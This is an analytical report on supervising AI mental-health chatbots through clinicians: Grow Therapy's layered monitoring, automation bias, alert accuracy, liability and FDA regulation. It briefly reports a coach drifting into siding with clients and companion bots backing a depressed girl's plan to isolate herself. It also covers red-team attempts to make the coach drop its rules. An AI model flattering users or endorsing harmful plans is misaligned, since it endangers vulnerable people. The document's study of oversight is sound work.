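Grow's first layer comes before anyone uses the coach. Clinical psychologists wrote instructions that limit it to reflection and practising skills. It must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through trauma or handle a crisis, and must refer the client to the therapist instead. The company tests new versions on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more than their prescribed dose of medication. A language model grades the coach's replies, and the company checks a sample of the grades against clinicians' ratings. Testers also try to trick the coach into dropping its rules.

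The second layer is a separate safety model that reads every message the client sends during the conversation. If Ruth describes a fight with her partner, the coach may ask whether she feels safe at home. If she describes active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the chat and alerts her therapist. The coach stays off until her therapist restores it, or until Grow's own clinicians restore it because they think the alarm was false. At any time, her therapist can read her conversations and switch the coach off for her or for all his clients.

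The third layer is meant to find problems across many conversations. A language model scores all of them for qualities such as empathy and safety, and psychologists and social workers read a selection. They give priority to safety alerts, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and include some chosen at random for comparison.

Reviewers noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also noticed that the coach tended to side with the client in disputes with other people. It carried over so much from earlier conversations that its responses gradually came to reflect the client's point of view, and the company reduced how much it retains. Requiring each user to have a therapist is no substitute for this kind of review, because a therapist who read only Ruth's chats might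 not have spotted either pattern.

### Flagged conversations and missing figures

Scult and colleagues report that reviewers judged flagged conversations to be low quality about four times as often as unflagged ones, so flagging is better than random selection at finding poor conversations. But they don't say what share of conversations the software flags or how many of the unflagged ones are poor, and the system's value depends on both.

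Suppose the software flags 5% of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers would judge 8% of the flagged ones and 2% of the others to be poor. The 5,000 flagged conversations would include 400 poor ones and the 95,000 unflagged ones would include 1,900, so the software would miss more than four-fifths of the poor conversations. To catch half of them at these rates, it would have to flag 20% of all conversations. The fourfold ratio also concerns quality in general, so it doesn't measure how well the software detects danger. Reviewers could also have inflated the ratio if they knew which conversations the software had flagged.

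The paper has no control group and reports no clinical outcomes such as PHQ-9 scores. It also doesn't report how many safety alerts there were, how many crises the safety model missed or how quickly therapists responded. It reports that clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a language model made that judgement, and people may sound more hopeful after any friendly chat. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, calls similar results "early signals, not clinical proof".

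Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They know the system better than outsiders, but they had a stake in which figures they published. More independent evidence may come from a study Grow has announced with Stanford, where researchers will test how leading AI models respond to cases that the coach's screening sent for human review. This should show how often the models respond harmfully, but not how many crises the screening missed, because the study will include only cases the screening caught.

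### Could therapists read everything?

Scult and colleagues argue that clinicians can't review every AI output at the scale that patients need. Their own figures suggest that Grow's therapists could at least read every conversation afterwards. The coach has had about 35,000 conversations a month. Over half of Grow's more than 25,000 therapists have at least one client who uses it, so at least 12,500 therapists could share the reading:

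35,000 conversations ÷ 12,500 therapists = 2.8 conversations per therapist per month

Smalley's figures of more than 100,000 conversations and 600,000 messages average out to about six messages per conversation. Reading three conversations of that length each month might take a clinician ten minutes.

That average doesn't show how uneven use is. If a tenth of these therapists had half of the conversations, each of them would have 14 a month to read. Use has probably grown, so the latest months may be busier than the average. If use grew tenfold, those therapists would each have 140 conversations a month, or about seven hours of reading at three minutes per conversation.

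Approving each reply before the client sees it would require somebody to be available whenever a client is typing. If half of the messages come from the coach, reviewers would have about 105,000 replies to approve each month, or roughly 145 an hour. At 30 seconds per reply, one or two people on duty could keep up on average, though busy evenings would need more. That workload is manageable at Grow's present size, but Ruth would have to wait for every reply, and the reviewers would spend their shifts looking for rare mistakes among mostly harmless messages.

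Jimini Health, which sells a chatbot called Sage to mental health clinics, seems to promise more supervision than Grow. It advertises "licensed clinicians maintaining oversight of every patient interaction". But according to the same announcement, every interaction is visible to the supervising clinician, who doesn't necessarily read it. In Pulse 2.0's *Jimini Health*, the chief executive, Luis Voloch, likewise describes a clinician who "maintains visibility" into how Sage is supporting the patient. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that clinicians have full access to the conversations so that they can be alerted when they need to intervene. By these descriptions, Jimini's supervision is much like Grow's.

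Jimini once made a stronger promise. According to an app listing on AppAdvice, patients' therapists will review all the activities they do with Sage. A reviewer for Choosing Therapy, a website that may earn commission from companies it reviews, tried the service before Jimini shifted its focus from treating patients itself to working with other clinics. She told Sage about stress in her life, and her therapist messaged her the next day with a question about her childhood. Supporters of a tether have this kind of supervision in mind, but sessions cost $200, and a therapist at a large clinic may not have time to do the same. Voloch says Jimini has seen better adherence to care and will work to publish many of its results.

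Regulators who want human oversight of every interaction would therefore need to say whether a professional must read each conversation or only be able to read it.

### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

Scult and colleagues also argue that reviewing everything could make patients less safe. They cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. This is a good reason not to have someone approve the coach's replies all night, but it is less relevant to Ruth's therapist, who might have three conversations a month to read. A more likely problem for him is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendations and disregard evidence against them.

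The study that most closely resembles clinicians approving a chatbot's replies is by Biro and colleagues. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

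The doctors may have been less careful in a simulation than they would be with their own patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, and errors are probably harder to catch when they are rarer. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study in which clinicians in actual practice accepted a quarter of computers' incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were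 82% and 46%.

Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan among doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received ChatGPT's advice with errors in three of six cases, and half received advice without errors. Average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in the group given errors and 84.9% in the other, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) puts the difference at 14 points, probably after statistical adjustment. Some of this gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, because the comparison group also had AI advice.

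Other studies found less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement because of bad advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes.

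The experts in the tissue study may have resisted bad advice partly because they had to make their own estimate first. Ruth's therapist could likewise read her message and decide how he would reply before looking at the coach's answer. Few therapists are likely to do this with every chat.

Scult and colleagues say that a human-on-the-loop system reduces automation bias, because clinicians concentrate on the conversations most likely to need them. But *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* points out that automation bias can also make people fail to act because the computer didn't prompt them. Ruth's therapist would make this mistake if he assumed she was fine because his dashboard showed no alerts. The article adds that automation bias can be reduced but not reliably removed, and that a heavy workload makes it more likely.

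### How many alerts are real

How useful an alert is depends on how many users are in danger as well as on how accurate the software is. Suppose 100,000 people use an AI coach in a given week. The safety model flags 90% of those in danger (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| Share of users in danger | Number in danger | Real alerts | People missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
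|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 150 | 135 | 15 | About 1,000 | 12% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 980 | 65% |

The 0.15% matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The 2% is a made-up figure for a group of therapy clients, who are probably at higher risk than the general public. The same software's alerts are mostly false in the first group and mostly real in the second. This is an argument for restricting AI to people who already have a professional, since the professional can take alerts more seriously if more of them are real.

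However, careful selection of clients reduces this advantage. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* tells therapists that the coach may be unsuitable for clients with active psychosis, a severe mental health crisis or poor insight into their condition. If therapists follow this advice, fewer users will be in danger, but a larger share of the alerts will be false.

Smalley says that Grow's system correctly identifies 99% of potential safety concerns. If that figure is its sensitivity, the system would find almost everyone in danger, but this would hardly make its alerts more reliable. In the first row of the table, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% would increase the share of real alerts only from 12% to 13%, while instead raising the specificity from 99% to 99.9% would increase it to 57%. Smalley doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but says the company would rather occasionally frustrate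 a client than miss someone in danger. For Ruth, a false alarm during a panic attack at 2 a.m. would mean losing the coach until somebody restored it.

Individual therapists wouldn't get many alerts. If 12,500 therapists shared the 100,000 users, each would have eight clients using the coach. In the first group, a therapist would get an alert about once every 11 weeks, and a real one about once every 21 months. After several false alarms, the therapist might be slow to open the next one.

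### Nights and weekends

Grow Therapy's *Use coach in the iOS mobile app* tells clients that the coach is not a crisis tool and that the company doesn't monitor it in real time. *Coach*, a Grow Therapy help page for therapists, says safety alerts appear in the therapist's dashboard. If a client sets one off at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the client will see crisis resources immediately, but the therapist may not see the alert until logging in on Monday. Therapists can consult the company about clients at risk, but Grow Therapy says this isn't an urgent or crisis service either.

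Atlantic Health has this gap too. Its *Virtual care platform terms of use* warn patients that staff don't continuously monitor or routinely review its AI tools. The gap could affect most alerts if people use the coach mainly outside clinic hours, as Virtua Health's patients did with Woebot.

A central team could respond to alerts much sooner. The first group in the table would produce about seven alerts an hour, so if each took 15 minutes, two people on duty could handle them on average. The second group would produce about 17 an hour and need at least five people. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes eight or nine full-time staff, which seems affordable for a service with 100,000 users. The staff wouldn't know Ruth, but they could read what she had typed and phone her, and they could do the same for Karim.

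### Time and legal risk

Grow Therapy advises therapists to look at a summary of each client's coach conversations, along with any flagged concerns, before a session. For a therapist with 20 weekly clients, this would take an hour and 40 minutes a week at five minutes per client, or five hours at the 15 minutes that the E-COMPARED trial required for reviewing homework. If insurers and the company pay only for sessions, the therapist has to do this work for free or skip it.

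Approving drafts can also create work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never received one, so staff had more to review. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between patients and doctors. AI drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions or included inaccurate medical details, and often took more time to edit than they saved.

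Access to the conversations may also expose therapists to malpractice claims. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the professional's care fell below a reasonable standard and caused harm. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist couldn't see what she told ChatGPT. If she had used a coach like Grow's, her therapist could have read the conversations, and a lawyer could have questioned any failure to do so.

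A court might look to professional guidance to decide what was reasonable. In *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells therapists who recommend or prescribe chatbots to their own patients to monitor the conversations regularly, understand how the chatbot responds to emergencies and establish protocols. Trainum's presentation for the American Psychiatric Association, *Patient-Provider Considerations* (2025), lists oversight, liability, documentation and cost among doctors' concerns about AI mental health devices.

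Grow Therapy tells therapists that they are responsible for their own clinical decisions. It keeps coach conversations out of the medical record unless the therapist adds details from them, and it normally stores them for only 60 days after care ends. If a client sues a year later, it may be hard to establish what the therapist could have seen, which could hurt either side's case.

How courts will treat transcripts that a therapist could have read but didn't is uncertain. Making therapists liable for everything in the transcripts may lead cautious ones to switch the coach off for all their clients, but never holding them liable would give them less reason to read anything. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* supports compensating injured patients without proof of fault, which would help patients but wouldn't give therapists a reason to read the transcripts. A narrower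 duty might work better, such as responding to alerts within a set time and reading a summary before each session.

### When patients know their therapist can read along

By default, Ruth's therapist can read everything she types to the coach. But Grow's clients can switch to a private mode, which hides their messages from the therapist unless the safety model detects possible danger. Scult and colleagues don't mention this mode. In its advice to therapists, the company says it is for conversations that clients are "not ready to share with you yet".

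Ramotar and colleagues note that people may be more open with conversational systems that they see as nonjudgmental. If Ruth knows that her therapist will read the chat, she might leave out her drinking, her doubts about the therapy, or thoughts of suicide that she fears would put her in hospital if she disclosed them. Her therapist would then be supervising conversations that omit these subjects, and she might discuss them with ChatGPT instead.

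Private mode may keep those conversations on the coach, where the safety model can still raise an alarm, but it hides the slow changes that a therapist is best placed to notice. A client who was becoming manic or dependent on the coach could keep every chat private and never trigger an alert. A false alarm also sends the therapist a message that the client meant to keep private. If only 12% of alerts were real, most flagged messages would be false alarms.

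An earlier Grow feature gave clients more control. According to OPEN MINDS, it asked them to write about their week, used AI to turn their answers into a list of topics, and let them choose which topics, if any, their therapist would see. A client who was hiding suicidal thoughts from her therapist, as Sophie was, could have chosen not to share them.

Grow hasn't published how many conversations clients keep private, or how much they hold back when the therapist can read along. The company could test whether visibility makes clients hold back by randomly assigning new clients to start in private or visible mode. The two groups should have about the same number of people with suicidal thoughts, so if the safety model detected fewer of them in the visible group, clients were probably hiding these thoughts or taking them elsewhere.

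## What happened when software required a prescription?

US companies have sold treatment apps on prescription since the late 2010s. Several failed commercially, though mostly for reasons other than the prescription requirement. A prescription needs a clinician only once, whereas Grow Therapy's coach is meant for clients whose therapist stays involved.

### What a prescription guarantees

US rules require a prescription for a medical device if people can't use it safely without a licensed practitioner's supervision. A company can sell a device over the counter if it can write directions that let an ordinary person use it safely. For a prescription device, the seller only needs a practitioner's order, even though "supervision" suggests continuing care. If Karim's doctor prescribes him an app, she has to decide once that it suits him. She doesn't have to check how he uses it, and he doesn't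 have to come back. A prescription that runs out after eight weeks is a slightly stronger check, because somebody has to decide again whether the app suits him.

Most mental health software doesn't require a prescription. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) explains how the FDA sorts apps. One that sends daily motivational tips isn't a medical device. One that teaches a daily skill to people diagnosed with anxiety may be a device, but the FDA considers the risk low and chooses not to regulate it. The agency concentrates on apps intended to treat specific psychiatric disorders, which it reviews before they go on sale.

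The sorting depends heavily on what a company says its software is for, so a company can often avoid review by not claiming to treat anything. In the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the minutes of its November panel, the psychologist Derrick Hull argued that Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for stress and relationship problems, could remain a low-risk wellness product under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, objected that wellness and treatment overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. If she is right, requiring prescriptions only for products that claim to treat depression will miss many of the conversations it is meant to make safer.

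### Why prescription apps struggled

In 2017 the FDA authorised reSET, an app from Pear Therapeutics for people with substance use disorders. It was the first prescription digital therapeutic, meaning software authorised as a treatment and supplied only on a clinician's order. Patients used it for 12 weeks alongside outpatient treatment. In the trial behind the authorisation, about 40% of patients who used the program stayed abstinent from alcohol, cocaine, marijuana or stimulants, compared with about 18% of those who had only standard treatment.

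Doctors wrote tens of thousands of prescriptions for Pear's apps in 2022, but many patients never filled them, and insurers refused to pay for many of those that patients did fill. If patients fill half of their prescriptions and insurers pay for 40% of those, the company gets paid for only 20 of every 100 prescriptions, although doctors have done everything the rule requires. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and its chief executive blamed insurers.

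The bankruptcy was mostly due to payment problems. Doctors were willing to prescribe the apps, and the bankruptcy isn't evidence that patients would have been safer or less safe without a prescriber. The unfilled prescriptions are harder to interpret. Some patients may have lost interest or been put off by the cost, but a prescription also adds steps before a patient can open the app, and some people drop out at each step.

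Insurers' reluctance is harder to explain by cost. According to the FDA minutes, an analysis by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products for insurers and employers, found that prescription apps for depression and anxiety improved results when added to usual care and generally saved money overall. Self-guided apps also saved money, while blended care increased spending. But John Torous, a psychiatrist on the panel, pointed out that many of the underlying studies used waitlists or inactive controls, which could exaggerate the savings too. Bradley Karlin, of the US health research agency ARPA-H, told the panel that insurers also worry because very few people keep using most digital tools.

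In 2020 the FDA authorised Akili's video game EndeavorRx as a prescription treatment for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Akili announced in 2023 that it would move away from prescriptions, and in 2024 the FDA cleared a version for adults to buy over the counter. That year another company bought Akili for a small fraction of its earlier value. Dropping the prescription didn't rescue the business, but Akili was already in trouble, so its history doesn't show how an app would do if it were sold over the counter from the start.

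Insurers also tend not to cover software sold over the counter. According to Karlin, they currently favour FDA-cleared prescription apps and don't yet cover conversational tools that work entirely on their own. Karim might be able to get an over-the-counter chatbot without a doctor's permission, but he would probably have to pay for it himself.

Woebot shut down its consumer app in June 2025, although the app had never required a prescription. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. Other founders made similar complaints at the FDA's panel. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi screens for depression using voice recordings, described long reviews and uncertainty over who would pay. A company has to pay for the authorisation process before doctors can prescribe its product.

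### Apps for people already in treatment

A prescription can tie a patient more closely to a professional if the authorisation also requires the patient to be receiving other care. In 2024, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, an app for adults with major depressive disorder who are taking antidepressants. According to Click Therapeutics, its original developer, patients are supposed to use it alongside outpatient care managed by a clinician. Since somebody has to prescribe the antidepressants, most of these patients should have a professional who sees them more than once. If therapy were her only treatment, Ruth couldn't use Rejoyn as intended, even though she sees a professional every two weeks.

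CT-155 is a similar case for schizophrenia. It targets negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation and pleasure, which antipsychotic drugs often leave untreated. *Boehringer and Click seek schizophrenia PDT approval after Phase III success* (Kartal Allen, 2025) reports that patients used it alongside their antipsychotics in a 16-week trial, which met its main goal. AJMC's *Investigational PDTs in Schizophrenia* (2025) says the comparison group had a control app, so the trial avoided the weakness of a waitlist. Boehringer Ingelheim, the drug company that developed CT-155 with Click, called the improvement clinically meaningful but didn't release detailed data with the announcement.

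The FDA cleared CT-155 under the name Motivista on 30 July 2026, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page published by the maker of another mental health app. Before the clearance, Boehringer gave Click the marketing rights and a $50 million investment, TechTarget reports. It is too early to know whether insurers will pay for Motivista.

Motivista shows that prescription software can reach people whom most chatbot trials exclude. But it isn't a conversational AI, so a good result in patients who already have a prescriber is weak evidence that a generative chatbot would be safe for them.

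### Paying for the app, or for the care around it

Germany has dealt with the payment problem more directly than the United States. Once the German medical device regulator lists an app, public health insurers have to pay for it. A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe the app, or the patient can apply to the insurer with evidence of a diagnosis that the app treats. Most patients have gotten their apps by prescription.

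The second route requires a professional only for the diagnosis. If Karim lived in Germany and his doctor had recorded his depression, he could ask his insurer for an app even if the doctor disapproved. This removes one obstacle Duffy and colleagues found with internet-delivered therapy, which is that sceptical clinicians can block referrals. But neither route gives him anyone to talk to afterwards, and guaranteed payment for software hasn't made blended care common in everyday German psychotherapy.

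Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has tried paying for the care as well. Sidley mentions its new codes and rates for digital mental health treatment, which took effect in 2025. Medicare uses one code to pay a clinician for supplying an FDA-authorised device and teaching the patient to use it. The clinician has to buy the device first, and the patient has to use it within a treatment plan the clinician manages. A second code covers the first 20 minutes a month the clinician spends on the patient's use of the device, including reviewing its data. To bill it, the clinician must speak live at least once that month with the patient or a caregiver. A third code covers each further 20 minutes.

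These codes come much closer to tethered access than a prescription does, because the clinician gets the monthly payment only for staying involved. Twenty minutes a month would also give Ruth's therapist about five minutes a week for her chats. The E-COMPARED trial required 15 minutes a week, which would take him about an hour a month, and he could bill for the extra time. But the codes apply only to devices that the FDA has authorised for certain uses, so they wouldn't cover a coach like Ruth's. A clinician who buys a device also loses money if Medicare rejects the claim, which moves some of Pear's problem from the company to the clinician.

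### The FDA's imagined chatbot

In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with diagnosed depression who were not in therapy. It also asked how their advice would change if the company dropped the prescription requirement, dropped the diagnosis requirement or offered the chatbot to younger patients (FDA, 2025).

| Version of the chatbot | Professional's role | Panel's reaction |
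|---|---|---|
| Prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Diagnoses and prescribes | Could widen access, with substantial safeguards |
| Over the counter, for people with diagnosed depression | Has diagnosed the patient at some point | Much riskier; perhaps for mild depression only |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression itself | None | Current AI can't do this reliably |
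| Over the counter, for several conditions related to sadness | None | Riskiest of the over-the-counter versions |
| Prescription, for patients aged 21 or under | Diagnoses, prescribes and keeps watch | Much stronger evidence needed than for adults |

Even in the first version, panel members wanted the prescriber to do more than sign an order. In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the psychiatrist Wayne Goodman said he would first want thyroid tests and information about the patient's drug and alcohol use, because a thyroid problem or substance use could be causing or worsening the depression. A chatbot might discuss negative thoughts with someone for weeks without discovering that they had an underactive thyroid.

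Goodman also wanted regular reports from both the software and the patient. When he refers someone to a therapist, he usually knows the therapist and trusts them to tell him if something is going wrong. If he prescribed a chatbot, he would feel some obligation to find out whether it was working, and might need to "change the dose" or stop it. An ordinary prescription makes the doctor feel responsible without giving her any such information.

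Other safeguards would work without the prescriber's attention. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, wanted the developer to provide the help that users would reach through a single-tap button, rather than rely on public phone lines. She also wanted the software to remind patients how long the treatment should last and to remind prescribers about check-ins. Melissa Clarkson, the panel's consumer representative, said a hotline number suddenly appearing on the screen might not help her in a bad moment, and she preferred a plan agreed beforehand.

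The neurologist Ray Dorsey said that regulators rely on doctors to report harm from drugs and devices, and asked who would report harm from a chatbot that people used alone. A prescriber who never hears from the patient again can't report harm either. The panel therefore wanted both patients and clinicians to have clear ways of reporting it.

Dorsey wanted companies to test a chatbot first with a clinician overseeing it and only later on its own. Jackson asked for trials with as few exclusions as possible, because companies may later sell to the people with complicated or severe illness whom their trials excluded. The two requests are linked because a clinician's oversight makes it easier to justify including high-risk patients, but it also makes the results less informative about patients who won't have a clinician. The panel also wanted trials to count missed warning signs, and the psychiatrist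 Omer Liran wanted researchers to ask about side effects such as isolation and "AI psychosis", which they would otherwise miss.

The panel suggested that the label include a clear statement that the user is talking to AI, along with who may prescribe it, its limits, its cost and a warning about overuse. Brooke Trainum, of the American Psychiatric Association, pointed out that people often ignore frequent alerts. People probably often ignore labels too.

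Some people who addressed the panel wanted more control, but Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, warned against rigid prescription-only rules. He argued that regulation had to allow for patients with several conditions, rapidly improving models and the millions of people already using unregulated chatbots. His position fits Karim's situation, since Karim can turn to ChatGPT if the prescription chatbot is too hard to get. But Jacobson has a stake in the outcome, because Therabot would be subject to such rules.

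### Selling it without a prescription

The panel became much more nervous when the FDA took the doctor out of the proposal. "This proposal would make me very nervous," Goodman said of selling the chatbot over the counter to people with diagnosed depression. He would limit it to people who score below 10 on the PHQ-9, which would exclude Ruth and Karim, who both score 14. He wasn't sure that a questionnaire people fill in themselves could guarantee that their depression was mild. Someone who wanted the chatbot could also understate their symptoms.

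Liran was very uncomfortable with the idea if no human provider was involved, but much less concerned if an informed provider could monitor the patient. Torous warned that this condition could become meaningless, because a company might have "one provider" watching a dashboard for five million patients and still claim to have a clinician in the loop. He wanted the clinician to understand AI and actually use the tool with patients. Chase Chick, chief executive of Gray Sky AI, told the panel that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. Without such a limit, a tether could let Karim use the AI even if his professional had no time for him.

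To check that users of an over-the-counter app had a diagnosis, panel members suggested scanning a record of it, having the diagnosing clinician set up the app, or selling the app like medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which US pharmacists keep behind the counter and sell only to customers who show identification. Clarkson worried that other people in the family might use the app on the same phone, though the panel's chair, Ami Bhatt, observed that families also leave pills lying around. Clarkson wanted evidence that the app wouldn't harm people without depression, since some of them were bound to use it.

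These checks differ in how much professional involvement they require. Showing ID at a pharmacy wouldn't establish whether Karim is depressed, and a scanned diagnosis might be ten years old. Only set-up by a clinician would involve a new decision, and an app that required it would be almost the same as a prescription app, even if it were classed as over the counter.

Dorsey suggested that before a chatbot is sold over the counter, it should go through trials with a clinician and then have years of safety data from thousands of people. He compared such a chatbot with condoms, thermometers and COVID-19 tests, which millions of people use with few problems. The standard is demanding, but companies could try to meet it by selling a chatbot on prescription, collecting evidence and later applying to remove the prescription requirement. The prescription stage would have to include enough people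 to detect rare harms, and Pear's history shows that reaching many people through prescriptions can be hard.

The panel was even more doubtful about a chatbot that diagnosed depression by itself. The chatbot would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and recognise suicidal thoughts. The computer scientist Joyce Ho thought a randomised trial showing human-level diagnosis would probably be enough, and that diagnosis was easier to test than treatment. The psychiatrists disagreed. Goodman said that clinicians themselves find depression hard to diagnose and that there is no biological test for it. Without one, a trial can only measure how often the software agrees with a clinician, and both could be wrong.

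Jackson gave a reason not to set the standard impossibly high. Counsellors with master's degrees already diagnose depression without medical tests, although they usually work with a psychiatrist or another doctor. She suggested that software might also need several layers of assessment. All this advice dates from November 2025, and Liran tied his discomfort to "today's technology". Models have improved a great deal since then, which may make missed diagnoses less common, but a text conversation still can't measure thyroid hormones.

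Clarkson also feared that affluent people would see humans while people without resources got bots. A tether would prevent one version of this, since nobody could be offered a tethered chatbot instead of a professional, but it wouldn't give poorer people a professional.

### Younger patients

The FDA counts patients aged 21 or under as children or adolescents when it reviews devices. For them, the panel wanted large trials run with child mental health specialists, limits on screen time, separate designs for different ages and continuous clinician oversight even after a prescription. The FDA's summary of the meeting also mentions special training for prescribers and education for families. Panel members were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter version.

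Their reasons went beyond the risk of bad advice. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, described seeing her own children completely absorbed in their devices instead of playing and being creative. A chatbot could give a 14-year-old sensible answers and still take up too much of her time. A doctor who prescribed the chatbot once wouldn't notice, but a clinician who received data on her use might.

The panel also saw a possible benefit for young people who can't see a therapist because of stigma or resistance from their parents. Requiring a prescription would often make private access hardest for those who would gain the most from it, because a teenager whose parents object to therapy may also need their help to see a doctor.

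### A pilot with a clinician always responsible

No company has yet obtained authorisation for the kind of device the panel discussed. When Moen checked on 29 September 2026, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. But patients may soon use one, because the FDA has started a pilot that lets selected companies offer devices before authorisation.

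The pilot, called TEMPO, is linked to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and rewards providers for improving patients' health. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, companies can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data from real patients. The device must be intended for use with outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician, and the exemption applies only within ACCESS. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine, one of which covers depression and anxiety. It expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

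Two of the first four companies work in mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. SonderMind offers an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic, whose homework app the NHS patients used, offers Unpacked, a service in which a generative AI voice agent delivers CBT by telephone.

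Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes how Unpacked works. The patient has scheduled 20-minute calls with the AI, which work even on a landline. A clinician is responsible for each patient, reviews progress and the content of sessions, gets safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic has set up its own medical group to employ these clinicians, so if Karim were 70 and on Medicare, he might be able to use Unpacked without already having a therapist.

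This is much closer to the supporter in a guided programme than to an ordinary prescription. It also avoids some of the problems with Grow's coach. Because the calls are scheduled, Limbic could make sure a clinician is on duty whenever the AI is talking to someone, but scheduling also leaves patients with nobody to call at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

The arrangement could still turn into what Torous feared. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, says the company can support far more patients because the supply of clinicians limits it less. He also says ACCESS's fairly low rates encourage companies to find cheaper ways to deliver care. A company that earns the same amount for each successful patient makes more money if each clinician covers more patients. The FDA's eligibility rules require a clinician's supervision but don't set a maximum number of patients per clinician, so the quality of supervision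 will depend partly on Limbic's staffing.

The pilot is also a limited test of safety. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, and that Unpacked also excludes people with several conditions. Patients must give enhanced consent before using a pilot device, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

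*Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that Limbic has some evidence of its own, including a randomised, double-blind evaluation of its therapy agents published in March 2026. But the public record doesn't show which evidence the FDA relied on. The pilot's data should show how patients do with an AI and a responsible clinician, but they won't show how much the clinician contributes, because every patient is supposed to have both.

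### How much risk, and whose responsibility?

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI across all of medicine. The paper is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes, as the FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out. In it, the FDA asks 26 questions and proposes judging the risk of each device function in two ways.

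The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices covers both what the software does and what could happen if somebody relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first as a scale that runs from giving information to directing someone's actions, acting under supervision, and acting alone. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of information and prescribing medication as an example of autonomous action.

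Therapy chatbots show why the FDA needs both measures. In Clark's test, companion bots supported a depressed girl's plan to spend a month in her bedroom. The bots took no action themselves, so they would be near the cautious end of the first scale, but the consequences could have been serious. The consequences also depend on the user, since advice to spend a quiet weekend alone might be harmless for Karim and dangerous for someone who is suicidal. A professional who selects suitable users can therefore reduce the risk without changing the software.

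According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also raises the possibility of stricter controls for software that patients use directly, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise errors. This is a reasonable but limited argument for involving a professional, since most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study failed to deal properly with errors in AI-drafted messages.

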